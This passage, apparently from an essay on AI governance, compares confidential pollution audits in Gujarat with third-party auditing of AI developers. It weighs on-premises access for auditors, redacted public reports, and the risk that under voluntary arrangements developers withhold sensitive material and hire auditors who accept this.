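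The Gujarat experiment suggests that an audit can change behavior without being public, since the reports went to the regulator and the plant. But a wastewater sample reveals few trade secrets, while an AI auditor might need to see model weights or details of how a model could help with a weapon. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving a few members of the audit team access on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted version. This is workable if the auditor can insist on access, but under a voluntary arrangement a developer can refuse to show the most sensitive material and hire an auditor who accepts the refusal.
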